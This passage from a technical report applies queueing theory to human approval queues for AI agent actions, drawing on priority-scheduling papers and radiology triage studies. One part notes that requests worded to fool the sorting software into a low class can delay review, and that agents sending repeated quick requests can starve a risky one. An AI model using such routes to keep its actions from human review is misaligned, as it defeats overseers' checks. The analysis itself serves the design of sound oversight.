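A scheduling rule can only move this waiting from one class to another. Each minute taken off the average wait for long requests adds 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 minutes to the average wait for quick ones. *Some parametrized dynamic priority policies for 2-class M/G/1 queues* (2018) describes the possible pairs of average waits as a straight line whose ends are the two strict priority orders, and a manager can choose any point between them. If long requests wait 30 minutes on average, quick ones must wait 57.

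The conservation law is consistent with the earlier finding that shortest review first cuts the average wait from 45 minutes to 15, because that average counts every request equally, while the law weights each request by its review time. Shortest review first lowers the average by moving waiting from many quick requests onto a few long ones. Putting the long requests first does the reverse and raises the average to 70 minutes.

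*On Kleinrock's Theorem* lists three assumptions: no reviewer is idle while a request waits, the order does not affect arrivals or review times, and reviews run without interruption. It does not list Poisson arrivals, and *An Alternative Proof of a Conservation Law for the Queue G/G/1* also extends the law beyond Kleinrock's original conditions. The second assumption is the least likely to hold for human reviewers. If a reviewer gets through ten similar requests faster by taking them together, reordering reduces waiting because it shortens the total review time.

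### The condition for starvation

A class has a finite average wait if its own load plus the loads of all higher classes is below 1. Kesten and Runnenburg state that if this total reaches 1 for a class, the average wait is infinite for that class and every class below it, while the classes above keep finite waits.

The class at which the total reaches 1 still gets the time the higher classes leave. Classes below it get a long-run share of zero. The next table shows both stages for the example in which quick requests go first and 1.2 long requests arrive every hour.

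| Quick arrivals per hour | Total load | Average quick wait | Long reviews finished per hour | Average long wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.9 | 9 minutes | 1.2 | 90 minutes |
| 18 | 1.0 | 11.5 minutes | 1.2 | No limit |
| 21 | 1.1 | 12 minutes | 0.9 | No limit |
| 24 | 1.2 | 14 minutes | 0.6 | No limit |
| 27 | 1.3 | 19 minutes | 0.3 | No limit |
| 30 | 1.4 | No limit | 0 | No limit |

When quick requests rise 20 percent, to 18 an hour, the reviewer still finishes long requests as fast as they arrive, on average, and eventually reaches each one. But the reviewer has no spare capacity to clear the backlog that builds up when arrivals cluster, so the average wait for long requests grows without limit.

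When quick requests rise 40 percent, to 21 an hour, they take up 70 percent of the reviewer's time. The remaining 18 minutes of each hour are enough for 0.9 long reviews, but 1.2 long requests arrive per hour, so the backlog grows by about 2.4 over an eight-hour day. A long request that arrives at the end of the third day waits about eight working hours, and later ones wait longer.

A dashboard of quick requests would not reveal this problem. Their average wait has risen from 9 minutes to 12, and even at 27 requests an hour it is only 19. The wait becomes alarming when quick requests alone fill the reviewer's time, and by then no long requests are being reviewed. A manager can see the problem early only by watching the lowest class. The same applies to missed cases, which are high-risk requests that the sorting step has put in a low class.

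Cobham's formula does not hold for a permanently overloaded system. He had originally stated that it did, but withdrew the claim in *Priority Assignment* (Cobham, 1955), a one-page correction, after John Danskin pointed out the mistake. At 21 quick requests an hour, the formula gives long requests an average wait of minus 157 minutes. It also gives quick requests an average wait of 16 minutes instead of 12, because it assumes that long reviews take up 40 percent of the reviewer's time when only 30 percent is left for them.

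If long requests go first, they can starve the quick ones instead. Only 0.3 more long requests an hour, or about two and a half a day, would bring the total load to 1. At that load, long requests would wait 11 minutes on average, while quick requests, including an unflagged request to revoke a stolen password, would have no finite average wait.

With Poisson arrivals, strict priority starves a class only when there is more work than the reviewer can do. Overload would cause delays under any rule. If the reviewer took requests in order of arrival, 21 quick requests an hour would make every request wait nearly two and a half hours by the end of the third day. Strict priority puts the whole shortage on one class, so waits in the other classes don't reveal it. The problem is worse when arrivals depend on earlier approvals, as with the two agents whose quick requests starved a long one.

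### Which class should go first

The order of review only shifts waiting from one class to another, so the choice depends on whose waiting does more harm. The standard c-mu rule puts the class with the highest c × mu first, where c is the harm from delaying a request by one minute and mu is the number of such requests the reviewer can finish per minute. Because mu is 1 divided by the review time, c × mu is the harm per minute of delay divided by the review time.

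Elmachtoub, Kanoria and Tan (2026), in *Joint Service Depth and Priority Design in Queueing Systems*, credit the rule to Cox and Smith (1961) and use it for jobs that a server can interrupt. Without interruptions, the conservation law leads to the same rule for two classes. All possible pairs of waits lie on a straight line, and the total cost of waiting rises or falls steadily along it, so the cost is lowest at one of the two ends.

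In the example, changing from quick first to long first shortens each long request's wait by 82.5 minutes, or 99 minutes in total for every hour of arrivals. It lengthens each quick request's wait by 66 minutes, or 990 minutes in total per hour of arrivals. Putting long requests first is therefore right only if a minute's delay to a long request does more than ten times as much harm as a minute's delay to a quick one. The next table gives the total harm from delays to one hour's arrivals, counting each minute's delay to a quick request as 1 unit.

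| Cost per minute of delaying a long request | Quick first | In order of arrival | Long first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 243 | 729 | 1,134 |
| 5 | 675 | 945 | 1,170 |
| 10 | 1,215 | 1,215 | 1,215 |
| 30 | 3,375 | 2,295 | 1,395 |

First come, first served isn't the sole best rule in any row, but it is the safest choice for someone who doesn't know which row applies.

A factor of ten may well be implausible for risky actions, because the risk of an action is different from the cost of delaying it. A change to a live customer database can do no damage while it waits for approval, and the team may lose little by getting the change later. The request to revoke a stolen password carries almost no risk if approved, but every minute of delay leaves the thief with access. If that delay cost 100 units a minute, the request's index would be 100 ÷ 2 = 50, and delaying a long request would have to cost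 more than 1,000 units a minute for it to go first. A queue ranked by the danger of each action can therefore put the wrong requests first, because a dangerous action needs a careful review, which can happen late.

The rule also assumes that each extra minute of waiting costs the same. A request with a four o'clock deadline might cost nothing to delay until then and a great deal afterwards. Elmachtoub and colleagues cite Van Mieghem's 1995 generalised c-mu rule, which covers costs that grow faster the longer a request waits. Under such costs, a low-ranked request can become the most expensive one to leave waiting, which is one economic argument for aging.

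Many approval tools have only a few priority levels, so someone must decide how many requests to put at the top. *Optimal Priority Assignment with Heterogeneous Waiting Costs* studied this for requests that differ in review time, in the cost of waiting, or in both. With two levels, it can always be optimal to give the higher one to every request that is "no worse than average", and at a sufficiently high load to "practically all" of them. The efficient design is therefore a large upper class and a small lower class that does most of the waiting. Quick first fits this design in the example, with 93 percent of requests in the upper class. Minimising total cost thus tends to concentrate delay on a few requests, and the calculation does not limit how long they wait.

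### Choosing the depth of review as well

The analysis so far assumes fixed review times, but a manager can also decide how thorough each kind of review should be. If long reviews took 15 minutes instead of 20, the load would fall to 0.8 and the unstarted work in line would fall from 40.5 minutes to 11. With long requests still first, their wait would fall from 7.5 minutes to 4, and the wait for quick requests would fall from 75 minutes to 20. Reordering the queue could not achieve this, but the shorter reviews would miss any errors that the extra five minutes would have caught.

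The depth of review also affects which class should go first. If reviewing a long request takes 15 minutes, delaying it needs to do only 7.5 times as much harm as delaying a quick one, rather than ten, for it to go first. Elmachtoub and colleagues studied the two choices together. In their model, a server handles patient and impatient customers, and deeper service is worth more. A planner chooses the depth and order of service to maximize its value minus the harm from delay.

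When patient customers are numerous enough and impatient ones are still worth serving, the planner does best to serve the patient customers first and keep their service short. Deep service for such a large group would delay everyone, and short service raises the group's c-mu index. The few impatient customers wait longer but get deeper service.

The paper tests the idea on published trials of a coding agent that ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model at five levels of reasoning effort. The agent attempted 113 programming tasks four times at each level. From the lowest level to the highest, success rose from 45.4 to 72.3 percent and service time, estimated from cost, rose almost eightfold. Most of the improvement came from the first step up, which raised success to 61.1 percent and increased service time to about 1.7 times its starting value. The last step added under two percentage points and took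 nearly 80 percent more time.

They then used these figures in a simulated queue where delay cost impatient customers a third more than patient ones. At one fixed level of demand, giving the patient group priority became the best order once that group was about 10 percent larger than the impatient one. In another test with many degrees of patience, choosing depth and order together gave about 7 percent more net value than choosing either alone. At lower demand, setting the order was enough.

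The servers in this study are AI systems, whose effort an operator can set exactly, but a human reviewer told to spend 15 minutes may spend 10 or 30. The model also assumes that depth is worth the same to every customer, whereas in an approval queue a longer look is worth far more for a database change than for printer paper. This assumption matters because, with a continuous range of patience, the model's best plan always gives the most impatient customers the shallowest service. In an approval queue, the most urgent actions would get the most hurried reviews, which is a bad policy if some of them are also dangerous.

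### People who work by perceived priority

A queue can follow strict priority without software to enforce it, because people often do whichever task on their list seems most important. Barabási proposed a simple model of this habit in *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* (2005). A person keeps a list of fixed length, and each task on it has a random priority. At every step, the person does the highest-priority task with probability p, or a randomly chosen one otherwise, and a new task replaces it.

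In Barabási's simulations, when p was close to 1, most tasks were done almost at once and a few waited extremely long. The probability that a task waits n steps falls in proportion to 1/n, much more slowly than the exponential decline that comes from picking tasks at random. This happens even with a list of only two tasks.

Vázquez, in *Exact results for the Barabási model of human dynamics*, solved the two-task case exactly. His formulas give the following figures.

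| Share of picks made by priority | Tasks done at the first step | Average wait, all finished tasks | Average wait, all other finished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 50 percent | 2 steps | 3 steps |
| 90 percent | 84 percent | 2 steps | 7 steps |
| 99 percent | 97 percent | 2 steps | 39 steps |
| 99.9 percent | 99.6 percent | 2 steps | 264 steps |

As more picks are made by priority, the average wait stays at two steps, but the delay falls on fewer and fewer tasks. When every pick is by priority, the person ends up always doing the newest task, and the other task stays on the list forever. The average wait then drops from two steps to one, because it counts only finished tasks and the stuck task never finishes. An approval dashboard that averages only over decided requests would likewise show an improvement at the moment a request starts to starve.

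Even rare random picks prevent this outcome. If one pick in a hundred is random, the probability of very long waits falls exponentially, on a scale of about 200 steps. Vázquez suggests treating a random pick as a task whose priority has jumped because it has waited so long, which would make random picking an informal kind of aging. Later, *Exact results for the Barabási queuing model* (2009) covered lists of any length and any degree of randomness, and *Critical transient in the Barabási model of human dynamics* examined the model before it settles into a steady state. The second paper found that with pure priority, long waits still follow a power law in this period, but with a different exponent.

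It is less certain that real people behave this way. Barabási's evidence came mainly from email records. One user's reply times fitted the predicted pattern, and message length had no visible effect on how soon the user replied, which suggests that perceived importance mattered more than effort. Critics replied that a log-normal distribution, another long-tailed curve, fitted some users just as well, and that under the model people would finish most tasks immediately, which the data did not show.

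Barabási, Goh and Vázquez, in *Reply to Comment on "The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics"*, conceded that the email records were too short to tell the two curves apart. Their answer about immediate replies was stronger. They measured reply times from the first email the user sent to anyone after a message arrived, which they took as a sign that the user was back at the keyboard, and a clear peak of immediate replies appeared. Both sides accepted that a few messages wait very long, but they disagreed about the exact shape of the tail and its cause. The email records show what people answered first, but not how important they thought it was.

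Barabási's result also depends on the fixed length of the list, which he justified by the limits of human memory. He noted that if tasks arrive and leave at independent rates, the model becomes Cobham's queue, which has a power-law tail only when the two rates are equal (a load of 1). An approval queue fed by random outside events is closer to Cobham's. But when each of several agents waits for a decision before sending its next request, the number of open requests stays nearly constant, as in Barabási's model.

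## How safety-relevant checks end up at the back

A strict priority rule protects only the requests that reach the top class. A safety check in a lower class can wait indefinitely, even under a rule that a team adopted for safety. There are four main ways this happens:

- The sorting step misjudges a risky request.
- The classes follow business urgency or customer value instead of risk.
- Teams overstate the urgency of their requests until the top class is full.
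- A high-priority action depends on another approval that is stuck in a low class.

### Missed cases

Suppose the reviewer in the example takes long requests first because they are riskier, and software sorts the requests as they arrive. If the software mislabels one in ten long requests as routine, it makes this mistake about once per eight-hour day.

The recognised long requests now have a load of 0.36, so by Cobham's formula they wait an average of 4.5 ÷ 0.64 = 7 minutes. The missed cases wait in the routine class with the quick requests, for an average of 4.5 ÷ (0.64 × 0.1) = 70 minutes. Without sorting, their average wait would have been 45 minutes, so a rule meant to speed up risky requests delays one in ten of them by an average of 25 minutes.

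| Share of long requests missed | Recognised ones wait | Missed ones wait | Average for all long requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 7.5 minutes | – | 7.5 minutes |
| 5 percent | 7.3 minutes | 73 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 10 percent | 7.0 minutes | 70 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 20 percent | 6.6 minutes | 66 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 50 percent | 5.6 minutes | 56 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 100 percent | – | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

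More accurate sorting shortens the average wait for long requests, but it slightly lengthens the wait for each one the software still misses, because more long requests go ahead of it. The average also hides how long the missed requests wait. At a miss rate of 10 percent, the average is 13 minutes, compared with 45, but the missed tenth accounts for more than half of the total wait.

As long as the total load is below 1, a missed case waits 1 ÷ (1 − load of the top class) times as long as it would in order of arrival. With a load of 0.36 in the top class, that is 1.6 times as long. A small top class delays missed cases only slightly. If its load were 0.05, they would wait 5 percent longer than in order of arrival.

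The gap widens when routine requests increase, because missed cases wait longer while recognised ones still wait 7 minutes on average. At 17 quick requests an hour instead of 15, missed cases wait 3.6 hours on average. At 18 an hour, the total load reaches 1, and missed cases have no finite average wait. At 21 an hour, a missed case that arrives at the end of the third eight-hour day waits nearly four working hours, and one that arrives after two working weeks waits more than twelve hours.

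If the reviewer handles routine requests in order of arrival, they eventually reach all of these missed cases, because recognised long requests take up only 36 percent of their time. But if the reviewer takes the shortest routine requests first, the missed cases also wait behind the quick ones. At the original load of 0.9, their average wait is then 5.4 hours. When just over 19 quick requests arrive an hour, the work ahead of the missed cases fills all of the reviewer's time, so nobody ever reviews them.

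These figures are based on random errors, but someone could also use the deceptive text that AWS warns about to get a request put in a low class. A miss rate measured on ordinary requests is a poor estimate of the rate for disguised ones.

### Ranking by urgency or customer value

Many queues rank requests by something other than risk. A company might put requests from its largest customers first, or requests that are holding up a product launch. Suppose half of all requests come from the largest customers and go first, whether they are quick or slow to review. They wait 8 minutes on average, and the other half wait 82. If risky requests are split evenly between the two groups, half of them wait almost twice as long as they would in order of arrival. A test of the software's accuracy would not reveal this delay, because the software has sorted every request correctly.

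The problem is worse if most of the risky requests come from the lower-priority class. If customers send only quick requests, and the long ones are internal maintenance that no customer is waiting for, putting customers first also puts quick requests first, and the long ones can starve.

The c-mu rule ranks requests by the cost of delay divided by the review time. If a team counts only lost sales as a cost, delaying a security check costs almost nothing, so the rule puts the check last even when applied correctly. To prevent this, the team would have to add the expected harm from delay, which is the probability that something is wrong multiplied by the damage each further minute would do. This is much harder to estimate than lost sales.

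### Checks without a deadline

Someone is usually waiting for a request to be approved, because the action can't run until the reviewer decides. An audit of past actions delays nobody and has no due date, so reviewers put it behind any work that has one.

Suppose the reviewer in the example also has to audit one past action every five hours, and each audit takes 20 minutes. This adds 0.07 to the load, for a total of 0.97. If audits come after everything else, they wait about 26 working hours on average, or more than three working days. If quick requests rise from 15 to 18 an hour, the approval requests alone fill the reviewer's time and the audits stop.

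For some actions, such as those in AWS's notify tier, an audit may be the only human check. Each action has a reversibility window, the time within which someone can still stop or undo it without compounding harm. If a company keeps deleted files for 24 hours, an audit that starts on the fourth day comes too late to restore them.

### Priority inflation

If requesters choose their own priority, each gains by choosing the highest. At a load of 0.9, requests in the upper of two classes always wait one tenth as long as those in the lower, so a team that marks its request urgent gets a faster answer whatever the other teams do. When every team does this, all requests wait 45 minutes again, as they would without priorities.

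The rare request that still carries a normal label waits behind everything else, for 4.5 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 450 minutes, or seven and a half hours. It could easily be a safety check, since software often creates these checks automatically with a fixed label, and no team is pressing for an answer. If the load of urgent requests reaches 1, the reviewer never gets to the normal request.

Safety-relevant checks can end up at the back even when teams are honest, because people disagree about what "urgent" means. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) note in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* that doctors who order X-rays often give incomplete information about urgency or use ill-defined labels such as "critical", "ASAP" and "STAT".

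Sorting software can also inflate priorities if its alarm threshold is too low. In simulations by Baltruschat and colleagues, the average wait for the most critical patients fell furthest when the software wrongly flagged 5 percent of healthy cases. With many more false alarms, the benefit almost disappeared because nearly every X-ray counted as urgent.

A company could assign the priority class by fixed rules, like those that determine which actions need approval, instead of letting requesters choose it. Someone would still have to resist each team's request for an exception.

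### Priority inversion

In operating systems, priority inversion occurs when a high-priority task can't proceed because it needs a resource that a low-priority task is holding. Medium-priority tasks keep running ahead of the low-priority one, so in effect they also run ahead of the high-priority one.

An urgent action in an approval queue can be delayed when it depends on a request that looks routine. Suppose urgent requests go first, then long ones, then quick ones. An agent wants to revoke a stolen password but first needs temporary administrator rights. The request for those rights looks routine and quick, so it goes in the last group and waits 76 minutes on average. The agent can then submit the urgent request, which waits another 4.5 minutes. The thief keeps access for more than 80 minutes, but the dashboard for urgent requests shows only the 4.5-minute wait.

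If an urgent action needs a routine approval and the routine class has no finite average wait, the urgent action has none either. A short wait in the top class therefore helps only if an action needs no approvals from lower classes. A plan that needs three routine approvals in a row would wait almost four hours for them.

The same delay can occur when an action needs approval from several people, which AWS suggests for financial transactions and data deletion. If the security team ranks a request first and the finance team ranks it last, the action waits for the finance team.

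Operating systems usually handle this with priority inheritance: a task that holds up a more important one temporarily takes on that task's priority. In the example, the request for administrator rights would move to the urgent class and wait 4.5 minutes. This requires the system to record which actions depend on which approvals. An AI agent may find out that it needs an extra permission only when a command fails, so its request should include the reason it needs the permission.

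### Evidence from radiology

Hospitals have the best measurements of what happens when software sets the order of human review. Radiologists traditionally read the scans on their worklist in order of arrival. Triage software now analyzes each scan first and moves those that may show a dangerous condition to the front.

Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, modelled this for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Their formula for the average wait of patients who have the condition includes those the software misses:

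W = s × W₊ + (1 − s) × W₋

Here s is the sensitivity, the share of these patients that the software flags. W₊ is the average wait for flagged scans and W₋ the average for all others.

In the main example, one radiologist works at a load of 0.8 and takes ten minutes per scan on average. One patient in ten has the condition. The software flags 95 percent of these patients and wrongly flags 11 percent of the others. In the model, the radiologist interrupts work on an unflagged scan when a flagged one arrives.

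If scans were read in order of arrival, everyone would wait 40 minutes on average. With the software, flagged scans wait about 2 minutes and the rest about 49. Patients with the condition wait an average of 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 49, or about 4 minutes, which is roughly 36 minutes less. The 5 percent whose scans the software fails to flag account for more than half of that 4-minute average. They wait about 9 minutes longer than they would in order of arrival. The increase is smaller than the 25 minutes in the approval example because flagged scans take up only about a sixth of the radiologist's time.

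At a load of 0.3, the software saves only a few minutes. The published version, *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, concludes that such tools help most where radiologists are few and busy. Patients the software misses also lose the most in those places, because waits there are longer.

Baltruschat and colleagues measured the worst case, which is hard to infer from averages. They simulated the chest X-ray worklist of a university hospital in Hamburg, using the times of 1,408 real examinations and the findings in 600 X-rays. Software looked for eight findings and ranked X-rays by urgency. Pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, ranked highest and appeared in about 4 percent of X-rays. The simulation covered 11,000 days and about a million X-rays. The times below run from the X-ray to the finished report.

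| Rule | Pneumothorax, average | Pneumothorax, longest | Normal X-rays, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 80 minutes | 890 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Software order, 18 percent of pneumothorax cases missed | 36 minutes | 1,178 minutes | 114 minutes |
| Software order, 5 percent missed | 37 minutes | 1,293 minutes | 102 minutes |
| Software order with a maximum wait, 18 percent missed | 39 minutes | 979 minutes | 114 minutes |
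| Perfect sorting | 30 minutes | 320 minutes | 132 minutes |

The software more than halved the average time for pneumothorax cases, but the longest time rose from about 15 hours to almost 20. Perfect sorting would have cut the longest time to little more than five hours, so the increase came from missed cases. Lowering the miss rate to 5 percent did not help, because a million X-rays would still include about 2,000 missed pneumothorax cases and one of them is enough to set the maximum.

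Baltruschat and colleagues then added a maximum waiting time, after which an X-ray moved to the front whatever the software had found. This cut the longest time for pneumothorax to 979 minutes and raised the average by only three minutes. The longest time was still 10 percent higher than when X-rays were read in order of arrival, and for several other findings it was more than 40 percent higher, so their claim that the rule solves the problem is too strong. They warn that if the maximum is too short, every X-ray ends up with the highest priority.

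The simulation could not produce starvation because the radiologist cleared the whole worklist every 24 hours. In an approval queue that isn't cleared daily, some requests could wait longer than any did in the simulation.

Results from real hospitals are mixed. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) collects several studies of software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. One found a significant reduction of 12 minutes for scans that showed a clot. Another found a drop from 52 minutes to 44, which could have been chance. For clots found on scans taken for other reasons, one hospital's median time fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148, but another study found no significant change. The largest reduction came where scans had been waiting longest, as Thompson and colleagues' model would predict.

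Studies of AI triage for bleeding in the brain also disagree. O'Neill, Xi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reprioritization of the Reading Worklist Using Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists reported scans with bleeding sooner when the software actively reordered their worklist. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* describes a test on nearly 10,000 head scans in Alabama, in which reports on scans with bleeding took longer on average with the software, and radiologists were less accurate. A model of the queue can't predict such results, because in it the software changes only the order of the scans.

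### Urgent conditions that no software looks for

Triage software usually looks for one condition, so a patient with a different urgent condition goes to the back of the queue with the healthy patients, even if the software makes no errors. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, also at the FDA, studied this problem in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025). By then the agency had cleared more than 87 such tools, and hospitals had begun to use several at once.

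The study's main case is a worklist of brain scans with three urgent conditions: a blocked artery and two kinds of bleeding, subdural and subarachnoid. One tool checks for blocked arteries and another for subdural bleeding, but none checks for subarachnoid bleeding, although the study ranks it as more time-critical than subdural bleeding.

For a radiologist who finishes each scan before starting the next, the study uses the same formula as Cobham's. If every scan takes 30 minutes on average and the load is 0.8, the study's other inputs give these average waits:

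| Condition | Does a tool look for it? | In order of arrival | With both tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked artery | Yes | 120 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Subdural bleeding | Yes | 120 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Subarachnoid bleeding | No | 120 minutes | 140 minutes |

The less urgent bleeding now comes well before the more urgent one because priority depends on which tools are available. A company with good software for detecting risky payments but none for risky permission changes would have the same problem. Each tool could still perform perfectly in its own test, since the test would cover only the requests that the tool was built to find.

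False alarms partly offset the delay. The tool for subdural bleeding examines the same kind of scan that shows subarachnoid bleeding, and every scan it flags by mistake moves up the worklist. When Mastrianni and colleagues made the tool flag more scans, subarachnoid patients eventually waited less than they would have without it, but subdural patients lost some of the time it had saved them. The study has no hospital data to confirm these results, because collecting them would require a hospital to identify every condition on the worklist and record when a radiologist opened each scan.

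Baruah and Rathore (2026) reach a more reassuring conclusion in *Translating Classifier Scores into Clinical Impact*. They simulated a worklist that ranks head scans by the estimated probability of bleeding. Across what they call realistic loads, scans of patients with bleeding were read much sooner, with "minimal delay" to other scans.

Load and staffing can explain most of this disagreement. Mastrianni and colleagues modelled a single radiologist to find the largest possible savings and delays. Baruah and Rathore varied the workload and the number of staff. The next table applies Mastrianni and colleagues' inputs to other loads, and to four radiologists sharing one worklist. Load is the share of each radiologist's time that the scans require.

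| Radiologists | Load | Average wait in order of arrival | Extra wait for subarachnoid bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 | 0.8 | 120 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 1 | 0.9 | 270 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 4 | 0.8 | 22 minutes | 4 minutes |

Most people would call the delay minimal with four radiologists, or with one who is busy half the time. The approval queue in the example has one reviewer and a load of 0.9, which is closer to the third row.

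The two studies also measure different things. Baruah and Rathore report the median wait for patients with bleeding. If the software recognises most of these patients, the ones it misses could wait for days without changing the median. Baruah and Rathore also treat all scans without bleeding as one group, so a delay to another urgent condition would be averaged with delays to healthy patients.

### How approving actions differs from reading scans

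A patient whose scan is waiting may be getting worse. Thompson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of stroke treatment in which 3.9 percent of patients ended up with less disability for every 15 minutes saved. By contrast, a missed case such as a risky database change may do no harm while it waits for approval. Delay is dangerous mainly when the requested action would stop harm, such as revoking a stolen password, or when the action under review has already run.

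Radiology studies can also treat errors as accidents, but in an approval queue an attacker can word a request so that software labels it routine. Scans arrive at the same rate however fast radiologists read them, whereas agents that send a new quick request after each approval can keep a mislabeled request waiting.

The radiology results are therefore stronger evidence for the general pattern that sorting helps recognised cases and delays missed ones than for any particular number of minutes.

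### Scheduling rules that allow for sorting errors

A scheduling rule can take the sorting software's error rate into account. Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024), in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, developed such a rule with content moderation in mind. It builds on Van Mieghem's generalised c-mu rule, for costs that grow faster the longer a request waits. That rule serves the class with the highest index:

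index = cost of one more minute's delay to its oldest request ÷ average review time

A naive version assumes the software labels every request correctly, so it uses the costs and review times of the class on the label. Lee and colleagues instead use averages over all requests given that label. They calculate these averages using the confusion matrix, a table that shows, for each true class, the share of requests the software puts under each label.

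In the approval example, 15.12 requests an hour are labeled routine, including 0.12 missed cases an hour. Suppose each further minute of delay does 1 unit of harm for every minute a quick request has already waited, and 100 units for every minute a long request has already waited.

- Recognised long requests have an index of 100 ÷ 20 = 5 for each minute of waiting.
- Routine requests have a naive index of 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 for each minute.
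- The corrected index for routine requests uses an average cost of (15 × 1 + 0.12 × 100) ÷ 15.12 = 1.8 units and an average review time of 2.1 minutes, which gives 0.83.

Suppose the oldest recognised request has waited 10 minutes, so its index is 50. A routine request must have waited 100 minutes to go first under the naive rule, but only 60 minutes under the corrected rule. Fewer than one in a hundred routine requests are missed cases, but delaying one is so harmful that the corrected rule gives all routine requests higher priority.

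The rule can't separate the missed case from other routine requests, so it has to speed up all of them. It also minimises total cost without guaranteeing a maximum wait for any single request. Lee and colleagues prove that no other rule achieves a lower total cost as the load approaches 1, provided the cost of an extra minute keeps rising at some minimum rate. The proof assumes the reviewer can interrupt one class of request to handle another, though they say the same method works without interruptions.

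They tested the rule in a simulation with real online comments, grouped into ten classes by whether they were toxic and which of five groups they mentioned. A language model predicted toxicity with 88 percent accuracy on average, but only 55 percent in the worst class. Measured against a scheduler that knew every comment's true class, the corrected rule's extra cost was about 30 percent smaller than the naive rule's, and 60 to 70 percent smaller than that of the best of 672 versions of a scheduler trained by reinforcement learning.

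Their results also suggest that a company should not choose sorting software by its accuracy. Among 500 versions of the toxicity model, those with similar accuracy differed by up to 15 to 20 percent in the cost of delay, and some less accurate versions did better. In the approval example, software that labels every request routine is right 93 percent of the time, because 93 percent of requests are quick, but long requests then wait 45 minutes. Software that recognises nine in ten long requests and wrongly flags one in ten quick ones is right only 90 percent of the time, but it cuts the average wait for long requests to 14 minutes.

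Another approach is to give doubtful requests their own class. Cai and Zychlinski, in *When AI Is Not Enough*, trace this idea to a 1961 paper by Van der Zee and Theil. Suppose the software in the example flags as doubtful every long request it would otherwise have missed, along with one in ten quick ones, and puts them all in a middle class. Those long requests then wait 13 minutes instead of 70, and the remaining routine requests wait 82. The benefit depends on how many of its errors the software flags. If it flags only half of the cases it gets wrong, the other half still wait about 79 minutes.

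Cai and Zychlinski add that a wrong label can lengthen the review, because a radiologist needs extra time to overturn the software's first opinion. If each missed case in the approval example took 30 minutes to review instead of 20, the total load would rise to 0.92 and the average wait in the routine class would rise from 70 minutes to 98. Cai and Zychlinski's scheduling rule gives credit for correcting such errors and can limit the average wait of patients who have the disease, whatever their label. They find that in extreme cases a hospital may do better without the software.

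All these corrections depend on knowing how often the software is wrong. Lee and colleagues warn that estimates from past reviews can be biased because the records mainly cover cases that people looked at. Error rates can also change when attackers flood the system or the mix of requests shifts. In an approval queue, a risky request that the software misses is never counted if it expires before anyone opens it, so the measured miss rate can fall even as more risky requests go unreviewed. Regularly auditing a random sample of routine requests, including expired ones, would correct the estimate, but only if the audit has a deadline or reserved reviewer time.

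## How reviewers' own behaviour changes the queue

Reviewers often choose their own order instead of following the scheduling rule, hurry when they fall behind, and stop reading closely after many approvals. The waiting-time formulas assume that none of this happens. A queue can therefore have short waits because people are barely reviewing the requests.

### Reviewers who choose their own order

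If an approval tool shows the whole list of waiting requests, the reviewer can open any of them, regardless of the configured order. Radiologists have similar freedom. Ibanez, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Discretionary Task Ordering*, analysed 2.4 million radiological diagnoses. Doctors tended to read similar cases together and to start with the cases they expected to finish fastest, and they departed from the assigned order more often as they gained experience.

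Cases reached the doctors' queues at random, which helped Ibanez and colleagues separate the effect of doctors reordering their cases from other differences between doctors. Reordering made the doctors less productive, especially when they picked the shortest cases first, though the loss shrank with experience. Doctors worked faster when similar cases happened to come one after another. But when they grouped similar cases themselves, they lost more time than the repetition saved.

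A reviewer who takes the shortest requests first has to look through the list to find them, and the formulas leave out the time this takes. If the reviewer in the example always takes quick requests first and spends ten seconds choosing each request, the load rises from 0.9 to 0.945. Quick requests then wait 10 minutes on average instead of 9, but long ones wait about three hours instead of 90 minutes. Software that sorted the list would save the reviewer this time.

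A growing workload can strengthen the preference for easy work. Earlier research had found that busy people work faster, up to a point. In *Task Selection and Workload*, KC, Staats and colleagues (2020) tested whether they also turn to easier tasks. They studied emergency physicians, who choose among the non-urgent patients in a full waiting room, according to the Kenan Institute's *Institute Insights*. The paper concludes, in the words of its subtitle, that "A Focus on Completing Easy Tasks Hurts Performance". If approval reviewers behave the same way, they pass over long requests most often when the queue is busiest, when those requests are also closest to starving.

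If reviewers choose quick requests first, a queue that is officially first come, first served can run as shortest review first. The change would not appear in the settings or documentation, but it would show in the average wait for each class of request. When requests are reviewed in order of arrival, quick and long ones both wait an average of 45 minutes. For any other order, the conservation law fixes the trade-off between the two waits, as long as choosing takes no time. If quick requests wait an average of only 18 minutes, long ones must wait an average of 79.

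The informal rule can also cause starvation. If the reviewer always prefers quick requests, the two agents described earlier can keep a long one waiting forever, regardless of the settings. A reviewer can prevent this by occasionally opening the oldest request, but nothing in the software ensures that anyone does.

### The reward for hurrying

Cutting long reviews from 20 minutes to 15 lowers the load to 0.8. When the reviewer takes requests in order of arrival, it also cuts the average wait from 45 minutes to about 14. The reviewer saves only six minutes an hour, but this doubles the spare time for clearing the queue.

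Saving the same six minutes on quick requests helps less.

| Review times | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes and 20 minutes | 0.9 | 45 minutes |
| Quick reviews cut to 1.6 minutes | 0.8 | 22 minutes |
| Long reviews cut to 15 minutes | 0.8 | 14 minutes |

Long reviews cause most of the waiting, so shortening them reduces it the most. In the example, the requests that need long reviews are also the riskier ones. A reviewer under pressure to reduce waiting therefore has the strongest reason to rush the requests that need the most care.

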